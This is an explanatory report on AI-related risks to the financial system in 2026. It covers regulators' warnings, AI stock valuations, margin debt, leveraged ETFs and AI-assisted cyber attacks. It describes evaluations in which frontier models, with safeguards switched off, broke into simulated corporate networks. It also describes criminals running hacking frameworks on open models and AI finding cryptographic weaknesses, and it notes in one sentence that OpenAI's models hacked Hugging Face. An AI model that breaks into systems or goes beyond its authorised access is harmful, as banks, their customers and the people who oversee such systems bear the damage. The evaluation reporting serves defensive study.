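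OSFI suggested that institutions trace which critical services depend on AI, including AI inside other companies' products. Under Guidelines E-21 and B-10, they can test what happens when the AI fails, keep manual procedures ready and work out how easily they could switch suppliers. They should report material concentrations to senior managers and the board.

Only OSFI could compare the results across institutions, as with the model inventories under E-23. The supplier data it planned to collect in 2026 could show how many institutions rely on the same AI company, though the outlook does not specify that the questions would cover AI models.

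Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has compared over-reliance on a few frontier models to the concentration of risk before the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web. The Next Web read OSFI's April email as a sign that regulators had begun to take the comparison literally. The visible part of the email doesn't support that, since it is about the time available to fix flaws. OSFI's July passage on shared suppliers is better evidence of a similar concern, though OSFI did not mention 2008 or suggest that the danger was on that scale.

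### "Technology-neutral", with one model named

When Reuters asked about the email in July, OSFI replied that it takes "a technology‑neutral, risk‑focused approach" to new technologies, "including advanced artificial intelligence models such as Mythos". It said it looks at how institutions manage the risks, not at the technology.

The Next Web found this hard to reconcile with a warning that named one company's product. OSFI named Mythos in the email, the April bulletin and the reply to Reuters, but it named no model in the July bulletin.

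The two positions are compatible if "technology-neutral" describes what OSFI asks institutions to do. The bulletin uses Mythos as an example of what attackers may soon have, but none of the recommended measures depends on it. For example, dividing a bank's network into sections protects it better whether the intruder uses Mythos, a cheaper model or no AI at all. OSFI also did not ask institutions to avoid Anthropic's products.

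The label less accurately describes what prompted the warning. OSFI sent the email three weeks after the meetings about Mythos and gave that model's capabilities as the reason for urgency. Naming the model probably helped technology chiefs, who could look up what Mythos had done but would have learned very little from the phrase "advanced AI".

### The October update

On 8 October, OSFI (2026) published *OSFI releases fall risk update focused on frontier AI*, which describes how risks to the financial system had changed since its April outlook. OSFI had listed AI among "other risks" in the spring but made it the main focus of the autumn update.

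OSFI wrote that frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026), a Canadian Press story published by BNN Bloomberg. OSFI called on institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing as the models improve.

The April bulletin already covered cyber, technology and third-party risks, but not reputational risk. Reputation matters to a prudential supervisor because banks depend on confidence. OSFI had written in the April outlook that an institution's liquidity could deteriorate rapidly if depositors and markets lost faith in it. If a cyber attack frightened customers, their withdrawals could therefore do more damage than the theft.

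In its autumn 2024 update, OSFI named AI as one of two risks that had intensified since the spring. In 2025, it emphasised tariffs and strains in the housing market instead. The 2026 update returned to AI, this time emphasising frontier models.

The Canadian Press reported that OSFI thought geopolitical uncertainty and economic change had also intensified risk. It did not report any warning about AI valuations or a new ranking of risks. The new focus does not show that OSFI had come to consider AI more dangerous than mortgages, because an update can concentrate on what has changed most without reordering everything else.

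Routledge had spoken more bluntly the day before, at the Toronto conference where he raised the idea of an AI safety code. He mentioned Mythos and other frontier models that criminals could use, as well as agents working with little human oversight. "That's frightening," he told reporters, according to Chouiekh. He thought that Canadian banks were generally prepared, but that some were ahead of others.

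The code would set a minimum level of safety or resilience, so that a weakness at one institution is less likely to spread to those it deals with. That would go beyond the two bulletins, in which nearly every specific measure is optional. The code would also be in some tension with technology neutrality, because it would single out AI even if it named no model.

Parliament was separately considering binding rules in Bill C-8, a proposed cybersecurity law. According to BLG, the bill would require operators of critical systems, including banking systems, to maintain security programmes and report material changes in their use of outside suppliers. It would let OSFI inspect records and order compliance at the banking operators it oversees. Fines could reach $15 million per violation per day for an organisation. The bill is about cybersecurity in general, so it would cover an attack by frontier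 AI but would not set standards for how a bank uses its own AI agents.

Either route would need staff who understand AI. Routledge said OSFI had enough staff overall but too few AI specialists, and that it planned to prioritize hiring them while federal agencies were under pressure to limit headcount.

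## How could AI valuations and borrowed money deepen a market fall?

Borrowed money deepens a market fall when lower prices force some owners to sell, because their sales lower prices further. Bailey thought that high valuations, a market dominated by a few companies and those companies' investments in one another had increased this danger.

A fall of the kind he described could go like this:

1. An AI company's results disappoint, and investors cut their forecasts for the whole industry. Expensive shares drop a long way.
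2. A few of these companies make up much of the stock index, so the index drops too.
3. The companies are one another's customers and shareholders, so losses at one weaken the next.
4. Leveraged funds sell the same afternoon, and brokers demand cash from customers who have borrowed.
5. The forced sales push prices down further, which sets off more of them.

### Why expensive shares have further to fall

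The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that high valuations often reflect investors' greater willingness to take risks and may make "outsized drops" in prices more likely. The Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* (2026) also warns that a shock is more likely to cause a sharp correction when valuations are stretched.

Suppose a share costs $250 and investors expect the company to earn $10 a share next year, so they are paying 25 times expected earnings. If the forecast drops to $8 and they still pay 25 times, the share falls to $200. But the bad news may also make them doubt the company's growth. If they will then pay only 20 times earnings, the share falls to $160, 36% below its starting price. A share that cost 12 times earnings would have less to lose from those doubts, because investors had not paid for rapid growth.

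### How losses could pass between AI companies

When a few companies make up a large part of the stock market, a problem at those companies affects almost everyone who owns shares. If ten companies make up 40% of an index and their shares fall by 20%, the index loses 8% even if every other share holds steady. Savers who bought an index fund to spread their risk would also lose 8%.

The links between the companies are harder to see. The Federal Reserve examined what it calls circular financing in its next stability report, published on 13 November 2026, according to the Chinese-language summary *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). AI chip designers often guarantee their chips' future value so that smaller companies can borrow against the chips. The designers and the hyperscalers also often buy shares in those companies.

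For example, a data-centre company might borrow $100 million to buy chips, and the chip designer might guarantee the lender that they will still be worth $40 million in three years. If demand for AI weakens and the chips are then worth only $15 million, the designer would owe the lender $25 million. It would have to pay when its own sales were probably falling and its stake in the data-centre company might be worthless.

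The debt, guarantees and future leases connected with this infrastructure may exceed $3 trillion, according to *聯儲局調查*, an account of the same report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. That total is not a forecast of losses, because a guarantee costs nothing if the chips keep their value, and a company that signs a lease gets a data centre in return.

Borrowing has also grown quickly. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of bond issues by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6%. If AI fell short of expectations, it would therefore hurt bondholders as well as shareholders.

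The Federal Reserve saw two possible outcomes in a downturn. The large companies might absorb the small ones' losses and protect the rest of the financial system, or they might turn out to be far more exposed than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. The outcome depends largely on the size of the fall, since a hyperscaler could rescue one failing partner much more easily than ten.

### When a broker forces a sale

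When an investor buys shares on margin, the shares secure the broker's loan. In the United States, the main limits on this borrowing are the Federal Reserve's Regulation T and FINRA's Rule 4210, both of which appear in FindKnowDo's *FINRA Publishes 2026 Schedule for Margin Extensions*. Regulation T generally lets an investor borrow up to half the price of a share. Rule 4210 then requires the investor's stake, which is the value of the shares minus the loan, to stay at or above 25% of the shares' value.

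Take an investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of savings and a $50 loan. The loan stays at $50 when the price falls, so the investor's stake takes the whole loss. The stake reaches the limit when

value − 50 = 0.25 × value

which gives a value of $66.67. The shares have then fallen by a third, and the investor has lost two-thirds of the original $50.

Below that point the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities. If the shares fall to $60, the investor's stake is $10, but the rule requires $15. The investor can pay in the missing $5. An investor with no spare cash has to sell $20 of shares, a third of the holding, to cover the $5 shortfall, because each dollar of sales reduces the required stake by only 25 cents.

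The 36% drop in the earlier example would cause a margin call here. Calls can come much sooner, because brokers may set stricter limits than FINRA's. At a 40% requirement, the same investor would face a call once the shares fell to $83.33.

Recent buyers are the most exposed. Someone who bought years ago and now has $200 of shares against a $50 loan could lose two-thirds of the holding's value before reaching FINRA's limit.

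### Why leveraged ETFs sell into a falling market

A leveraged ETF has to adjust its position every day, however little its index moves. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of assets and targets twice the daily return of an index. It needs $20 billion of exposure, which it usually gets partly through derivatives. If the index falls 5%, the exposure shrinks to $19 billion. The fund has lost $1 billion, so it has $9 billion of assets left. It now needs only $18 billion of exposure, so it must sell $1 billion.

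In general, a fund with assets A and multiple L must trade

A × L × (L − 1) × r

after a daily return of r. A negative answer means a sale. The amount rises steeply with the multiple, and it is also negative for inverse funds, which aim to gain when the index falls. The table shows what four $10 billion funds would have to do after a 5% fall.

| Multiple | Assets after the fall | Exposure after the fall | Exposure the fund needs | Trade |
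|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9.0 billion | $19.0 billion | $18.0 billion | Sell $1 billion |
| 3 | $8.5 billion | $28.5 billion | $25.5 billion | Sell $3 billion |
| −1 | $10.5 billion | −$9.5 billion | −$10.5 billion | Sell $1 billion |
| −2 | $11.0 billion | −$19.0 billion | −$22.0 billion | Sell $3 billion |

Funds that bet on a rise and funds that bet on a fall both sell after prices fall and buy after prices rise, so their trades do not cancel each other out. Their buying can also help to inflate prices in good times.

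Leveraged ETFs tend to trade in the last few minutes before the market closes, according to *杠杆ETF爆炸式增长，对美股的影响已不容忽视*, in which 李 summarizes work by the Bloomberg strategist Simon White. A large order at that time can move the price sharply when few other traders are active.

New money can offset the selling. If investors responded to the 5% fall by putting $500 million into the two-times fund, the fund would need another $1 billion of exposure and would have nothing to sell. The formula applies only when investors neither add nor withdraw money, and in a panic they might withdraw it.

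### How much have investors borrowed?

Customers of US brokers owed $1.45 trillion on margin at the end of October 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives, which tracks FINRA's data. That was 2.3% less than in September but far more than they owed a year or two earlier.

| End of month | US margin debt |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | $0.80 trillion |
| April 2025 | $0.85 trillion |
| August 2025 | $1.06 trillion |
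| December 2025 | $1.23 trillion |
| June 2026 | $1.50 trillion |
| September 2026 | $1.48 trillion |
| October 2026 | $1.45 trillion |

The first three figures come from FINRA's *Margin Statistics*. June was the peak, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026). Two weeks before Bailey wrote his letter, Wong and Mulvey (2026) reported in *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market* that margin debt was 50% higher than a year earlier.

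Margin debt looks small relative to the whole stock market. Wealth in America, a website that compiles official data, calculated that it equaled 1.13% of the value of US shares at the end of 2025. Margin debt grew by about 18% between then and October, so that percentage has probably risen unless stock prices went up as much.

Investors' cash for meeting margin calls has not kept pace with their borrowing. In August 2025, customers owed their brokers about $690 billion more than they held in cash in their brokerage accounts. By October 2026, the gap was $1,025 billion. It may understate the problem, because the customers with spare cash may not be the ones who borrowed.

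Some analysts use margin debt to try to predict a crash. In October, Bank of America's Paul Ciana pointed out that borrowing had slowed after extreme growth, a pattern that preceded every major market peak since 2000 (Ehsan, 2026, *Wall Street’s Borrowing Binge Is Slowing*). Annual growth in margin debt had dropped from 53.7% in May to 31.4% in September.

The record is too short to support much confidence in this signal. Advisor Perspectives compared share prices with a related measure, investors' cash minus their margin debt. This measure reached its low six months before the market peak in 2000, two months before the 2021 peak and in the same month as the 2025 peak. Advisor Perspectives concluded that there were too few episodes to treat it as a leading indicator. Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* sensibly argues that margin debt helps to show how vulnerable the market is but is much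 less useful for predicting when it will fall.

Margin loans are only part of the market's leverage. According to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's November report, hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a few funds accounted for most of it. OSFI's concern about banks that lend to such investors involves the same kind of forced selling.

### What FINRA does about margin

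FINRA has two jobs that matter here. It publishes the data on margin debt and it writes margin rules for brokers.

Rule 4521(d) requires brokers to report their customers' total margin loans and cash balances as of the last business day of each month. FINRA generally publishes the combined figures in the third week of the following month. The margin total does not separate individuals from hedge funds and other large customers, so it is an imperfect measure of the retail borrowing that worried Bailey. It also excludes loans taken out and repaid within the same trading day.

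FINRA changed its rules for that last group in 2026. Previously, a customer who bought and sold the same security within a day at least four times in five business days usually counted as a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. New intraday margin standards replaced both the trade count and the minimum on 4 June, according to FINRA (2026), which called the old requirements outdated. Brokers that need more time have until 20 October 2027 to switch.

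The case for the change is that the old rule counted trades instead of measuring risk. A customer with $20,000 who made four $500 trades in a week could break it, while one with $30,000 could borrow heavily to make a much bigger bet. The rule could also encourage risk, because a small investor who had used up the week's trades might hold a falling share overnight to avoid making another. A standard based on the positions a customer holds during the day addresses risk more directly.

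However, the $25,000 minimum kept people with small savings from trading rapidly with borrowed money. Many of them can now do so, and they are the customers least able to meet a margin call. FINRA also removed the minimum when margin debt was close to a record.

The new standards are better designed to protect brokers from unpaid loans, but it is less clear whether they protect small investors. They did not cause the earlier build-up of debt, which was fastest in May, before they took effect. The monthly statistics will not show much of their effect either, because day traders usually repay their loans by the evening.

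### Do AI profits justify the prices?

Investors who think the market is reasonably priced have some good evidence. According to 樊, the price of US shares relative to expected earnings fell over the year to November because earnings forecasts rose. In a pure bubble, prices would normally rise faster than earnings. Hyperscalers also have strong cash flows, which limited their need to borrow at least until 2026.

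However, the Federal Reserve still judged valuations to be high. The ratio of prices to earnings remained above its historical median. The equity premium, the extra return investors can expect for holding shares instead of safe bonds, was near the low end of its historical range. Higher bond yields help explain why shares still offered little extra return after becoming cheaper relative to earnings. When safe bonds yield more, investors have less reason to pay high prices for risky shares. Yields on US government bonds had risen considerably since the May report, and in August the Treasury had intervened to cap long-term yields at multi-decade highs, as Wealth Professional noted.

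Forecast earnings are also less reliable when the companies finance one another. If a chip designer invests $1 billion in an AI company that spends it on chips, the designer records $1 billion of sales. The sales are real, but they may not recur unless the AI company finds its own customers. A fall in AI investment would therefore reduce the earnings that make current prices look reasonable.

The Federal Reserve compared data centre construction with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, and thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the boom. Many people who bought telecoms shares in 1999 lost most of their money, even though the internet did change the economy as its supporters expected. AI companies' shares could likewise fall if the profits arrive late or go to other companies, even if AI is as useful as its supporters hope.

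In the survey for the November report, 87% of respondents named AI as a prominent risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, according to 信報. Some of them were thinking of cyber attacks or complex financing rather than share prices. Concern among professionals is also a poor guide to when a market will fall, and when most people already fear a fall, some will have reduced their borrowing.

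None of this shows whether AI shares are overpriced, but Bailey's argument about leverage applies either way. Forced selling can begin after any large disappointment, even one that later proves mistaken.

### Are leveraged funds too small to matter?

Leveraged ETFs held $230 billion worldwide at the end of July 2026, about 1% of all ETF assets, according to *Friday Facts*, an analysis for the data company LSEG (Glow, 2026). They took in $15.3 billion of new money in the first seven months of the year, less than 1% of the total for all ETFs. Glow concluded that the data did not show increased demand for them, but he still thought Bailey's warning was generally justified because investors might sell these funds in large amounts if markets fell sharply.

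Glow's figures on new money don't capture growth from rising prices. When a leveraged fund's investments rise in price, the fund grows and must trade more each day, even if nobody buys into it. Leveraged funds' share of ETF assets rose from a three-year low of 0.94% at the end of March to a three-year high of 1.32% in June, before falling back. The funds therefore had to trade unusually large amounts in 2026, even though demand for them may have been ordinary.

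If all $230 billion were in two-times funds and everything they held fell 5%, the funds would have to sell $23 billion in one day. If it were all in three-times funds, they would have to sell $69 billion. The true amount depends on the mix of funds and which shares fall.

White's estimate is in the same range. Around the end of June, he estimated that US leveraged and inverse share funds held nearly $200 billion in assets and needed to trade more than $50 billion on some days. Three-times funds with that much in assets would have to trade $50 billion after a move of about 4%. A daily move that large would be unusual for a broad index but not for chip shares, in which many of the biggest funds specialise.

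By comparison, total US margin debt shrank by $87 billion between January and April 2025, when share prices fell sharply. That was a net change over three months, and investors may have repaid much of that amount by choice. Even so, the comparison suggests that leveraged funds can produce more concentrated selling than margin loans several times their size.

White found that the funds' trades had also reached a record relative to the average daily volume of the most popular S&P 500 futures contract, so they were growing faster than the market that has to absorb them. The ratio alone does not prove that the trades are dangerous, because it could be a record and still be small. US markets handle far more than $50 billion of trading on a normal day.

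The effect is probably greatest in single shares. Suppose a two-times fund with $5 billion in net assets follows one chip company, and the company's shares fall 10% in a day. The fund must sell $1 billion of its exposure, most of it near the close. The market for S&P 500 shares could easily absorb an order that size, but the market for one company's shares might not.

By the time Bailey wrote, assets in US leveraged chip funds had already fallen by $63 billion from their June peak, to $100 billion in July, according to *美国杠杆半导体ETF资产规模从峰值暴跌630亿美元，创4月以来最大回撤*, a note from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The amounts are doubtful because they would put chip funds alone at $163 billion at the peak, leaving little of White's total for every other leveraged fund. The note may count exposure instead of assets. Still, the direction of the change matches Glow's figures and is consistent with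 Bailey's remark that "recent weeks" had shown how leverage can worsen a decline.

### What has happened since August

In a milder decline since then, the S&P 500 fell 1.1% in October, according to Advisor Perspectives, and margin debt fell by about $35 billion. Those figures are consistent with an orderly reduction in borrowing.

Randall (2026), in *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week*, reports that shares fell across the market in the week to 20 November, with technology companies among the worst hit, but US ETFs still took in $33.9 billion of new money. Investors moved into more defensive funds instead of leaving the market, and total US ETF assets passed $15.2 trillion.

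This suggests that a sharp drop in technology shares need not set off a rush to sell. It is weaker evidence about leverage, because the total for all ETFs can rise while leveraged funds sell heavily. The week's fall was also far smaller than the one-third drop that would bring an investor who had borrowed half the purchase price down to FINRA's minimum.

FINRA is due to publish its margin figures for November in the third week of December. A sudden drop in margin debt would suggest that some investors had to sell or decided to cut their risk. If the debt barely changed, most borrowers kept their loans through the sell-off and would still have them when the next one began.

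## How could AI-assisted cyber attacks threaten the whole financial system?

An AI-assisted cyber attack would threaten the whole financial system if it stopped many institutions at once from making payments or trading, or made people stop trusting the records of who owns what. None of the official warnings or news accounts discussed here describes an AI-assisted attack that had done either by early December 2026. But the best AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks, and criminals have begun to use AI in real attacks.

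### From a software flaw to a run on banks

Such an attack begins when an attacker learns of a flaw in widely used software. A patch can reveal the flaw, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see which part was changed. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to make this comparison, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). A firm that installs the patch late may therefore be an easier target than it was before the patch came out.

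A cyber attack usually damages only one firm, but an intruder at a company that runs the payment software for 30 banks could stop payments at all 30 at once.

Blocked payments then cause trouble at banks whose systems still work. A bank that expects to receive $300 million in the morning may plan to use it for its own payments in the afternoon. If the money doesn't arrive, the bank has to borrow, use its reserves or pay late, and paying late leaves the next bank short.

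A mild version of this happened on 16 November 2026, when a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions. Thousands of people reported trouble with their accounts at several large US banks and with Zelle, a service for sending money between banks. JPMorgan said this was "not a systemic issue", because other banks had slow transactions only when they dealt with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). It would be harder to describe the fault that way if it had lasted a week or hit five of the largest banks at once.

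Trading can stop in a similar way. A broker that cannot see its customers' holdings cannot safely sell for them, and a customer who cannot sell may be unable to meet a margin call. An outage would therefore do more harm during a sharp market fall than on a quiet day.

The last step is a loss of confidence. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's published list of serious threats, includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Martin reports that restoring the systems could take years, and that doubts about account balances and transaction records could set off widespread withdrawals. This is a worst case, not a forecast. It would be worse than a long outage because a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash, but lending cannot restore lost records of what each customer owned.

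The path can break at any stage:

| Stage | What could break the path |
|---|---|
| An attacker finds a flaw | The software's maker finds and fixes it first, or AI developers keep their strongest hacking tools from most users |
| The attacker exploits it before firms patch | Firms install the patch quickly, or divide their networks so that one break-in reaches little |
| Many firms lose service together | Firms switch to another supplier or to manual procedures |
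| Payments or trading stop | Central banks lend to sound banks, and payment systems handle urgent payments first |
| People lose confidence | Firms restore accurate records from backups that the attacker could not reach |

The measures near the top of the table work only if firms act faster than the attacker. Those near the bottom can still work after a break-in, whether or not the attacker used AI. That is a good reason for Bailey's emphasis on recovery and offline backups. FINRA's tracking of suppliers helps with the measures in the middle by warning firms when a supplier they share has a known weakness.

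### What a shared supplier can do without an attack

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems on the same day, though nobody had attacked them.

The Canadian report's figure of $5.4 billion in losses refers to this outage. It counts only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, so the worldwide total must be larger.

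The CrowdStrike outage shows how fast a failure at one supplier can spread, but it did not become a financial crisis. CrowdStrike knew what it had changed and could withdraw the update, and the crash did not destroy its customers' records. An attacker with the same reach could hide the cause and attack the backups.

### How good are AI models at breaking into networks?

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 it published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had prompted meetings between regulators and bank chiefs that month.

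The AI Security Institute used two kinds of test, one of which was "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore built simulated networks too, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to gaining full control of it. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

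Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos did better in May. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results for three OpenAI models on a much harder range.

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
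| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The change from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, since the institute made only ten attempts each time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Zero Energy results, because a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is therefore probably above 78%.

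Zero Energy is also a more realistic test. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no weak route planted for models to find, and it followed many standard defensive practices. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

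GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. At the median price, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, less than many companies would pay for a few weeks of a skilled tester's time. Bailey warned about this change in the economics of cyber attacks.

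These results have important limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same help.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching for intruders.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
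- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

Zero Energy is a poor guide to whether a model could attack a large bank undetected, because a large bank has staff who watch its network day and night. It may be a better guide to the risk at a small brokerage. A large bank may also depend on a small supplier whose defences more closely resemble those of the simulated company.

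The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they showed. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with almost threefold at the older one. Mythos Preview then exceeded even the faster trend.

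OpenAI has tried to keep the strongest capabilities away from attackers. It said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cyber abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Such limits can delay attackers, but not those who use models that are already freely available.

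### Attacks outside the test range

OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' hack of Hugging Face in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

For most of the year, criminals' use of AI was less visible than the increase in software patches. Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but by late September attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts still had not seen a matching increase in exploitation.

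Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed hacking frameworks designed for authorised security tests, which criminals were running on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent was ARTEX, the tool the FBI had linked to thefts from South Korean financial institutions. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

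The two November statements can both be true if AI was helping software makers find new flaws while criminals used it to exploit old ones that organisations had never fixed. In that case, a bank that was slow to do routine maintenance was in more danger in November than one that needed a few extra days to install the newest patch.

The South Korean thefts did not stop payments or make people doubt their bank balances, so they fall well short of a systemic event.

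### Why faster patching can cause outages

Bailey and OSFI warned that hurried patching can itself cause disruption. The danger is greater when firms share software, because many banks could rush to install the same faulty patch on the same night and cause the simultaneous disruption they were trying to prevent.

The outages of November 2026 offer a rough test of how often this happens. Within a week, Microsoft, JPMorgan, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious failures. The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

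Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to AI. In October, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this is what happened at the NSA. The agency said the network went down during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account.

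Microsoft and Apple also had trouble after changing their own systems. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer. It said AI was not the cause but did not explain what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update. JPMorgan described its problem as a software bug, and the FAA had a network malfunction.

At least three of these five outages followed software changes or maintenance, but only one followed an urgent repair of flaws that AI had helped to find. This supports the general warning that updates are risky, but it is weak evidence that AI has already made outages more common, because companies had failed updates long before they had AI.

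Banks still have good reason to fix known flaws. They can reduce the risk by installing patches in stages, keeping a way to reverse them, and restricting access to the faulty system in the meantime. But staged installation leaves the last machines exposed the longest, and attackers who use AI need less time to reach them.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks rely on encryption to hide a customer's password as it crosses the internet, and on digital signatures, which can show that a payment instruction came from the customer's bank.

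On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

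In their statement, the companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to resist future quantum computers. They do not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or mention banks, so outsiders cannot tell which payment systems use the weak algorithms or how much computing power an attack would need.

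Even so, the announcement should concern financial regulators. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, including old systems that nobody has updated for years, whereas an ordinary flaw is a mistake in one program that its maker can correct. If banks use the algorithm for signatures, a successful attacker might forge convincing payment instructions. That would lead directly to the last stage of the path, because people could no longer trust the records.

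The remedy is to move to the newer standards, and the companies have brought forward their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, had already backed the US government's call for a faster move (Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026)). Their support matters to banks that rent computers from them, but a bank still has to find and replace the old algorithms in its own software. Rushing that work carries the same danger as any other rushed update, but on a larger scale.

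In July, Anthropic's researchers had already used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The December findings, by contrast, concern cryptography that already protects the internet.

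The NCSC offered the reassurance that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. That was true of the criminals it had observed, but these discoveries indicate that AI can also find new weaknesses. The companies have restricted access to their findings, though they point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

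Defenders have advantages. A software maker can use AI to search its own code for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker often has to work from the outside. One fix can also protect every customer who installs it. Shared suppliers make the financial system fragile in an outage, but they also mean that a single fix at a cloud company may protect hundreds of banks.

There are signs that this is working. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in October alone (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter saying AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built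 up for years. They called this the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Several signatories sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial interest in urging companies to buy better defences.

Bailey accepted part of this argument, writing that frontier AI "offers significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defense" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The FSB was looking at how financial firms could safely use the models for defense.

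Because the AI Security Institute found that models did better the more computing they used, the analyst Drew Breunig argued that a defender must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them (Willison, 2026). A large software maker can probably afford this because it can spread the cost over millions of customers, but the maker of a specialised program used by 20 small insurers may not be able to.

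Defenders must also repair the flaws they find, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. For example, a criminal loses little if his AI agent crashes the computer it is attacking, but a bank's defensive agent could cause an outage by shutting down a payment system by mistake.

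For now, attackers probably have the advantage against organisations that are slow to patch, while well-resourced software makers may be gaining ground. Software makers' record numbers of patches don't establish who is ahead, because they show how many flaws defenders have found, not how many remain.

Better evidence would be a fall in successful break-ins at financial firms even as attempts increase. It would also help to know whether firms are installing urgent patches before attacks begin and recovering from attacks faster. If defenders are winning, these measures should improve at small institutions and suppliers as well as at the largest banks.

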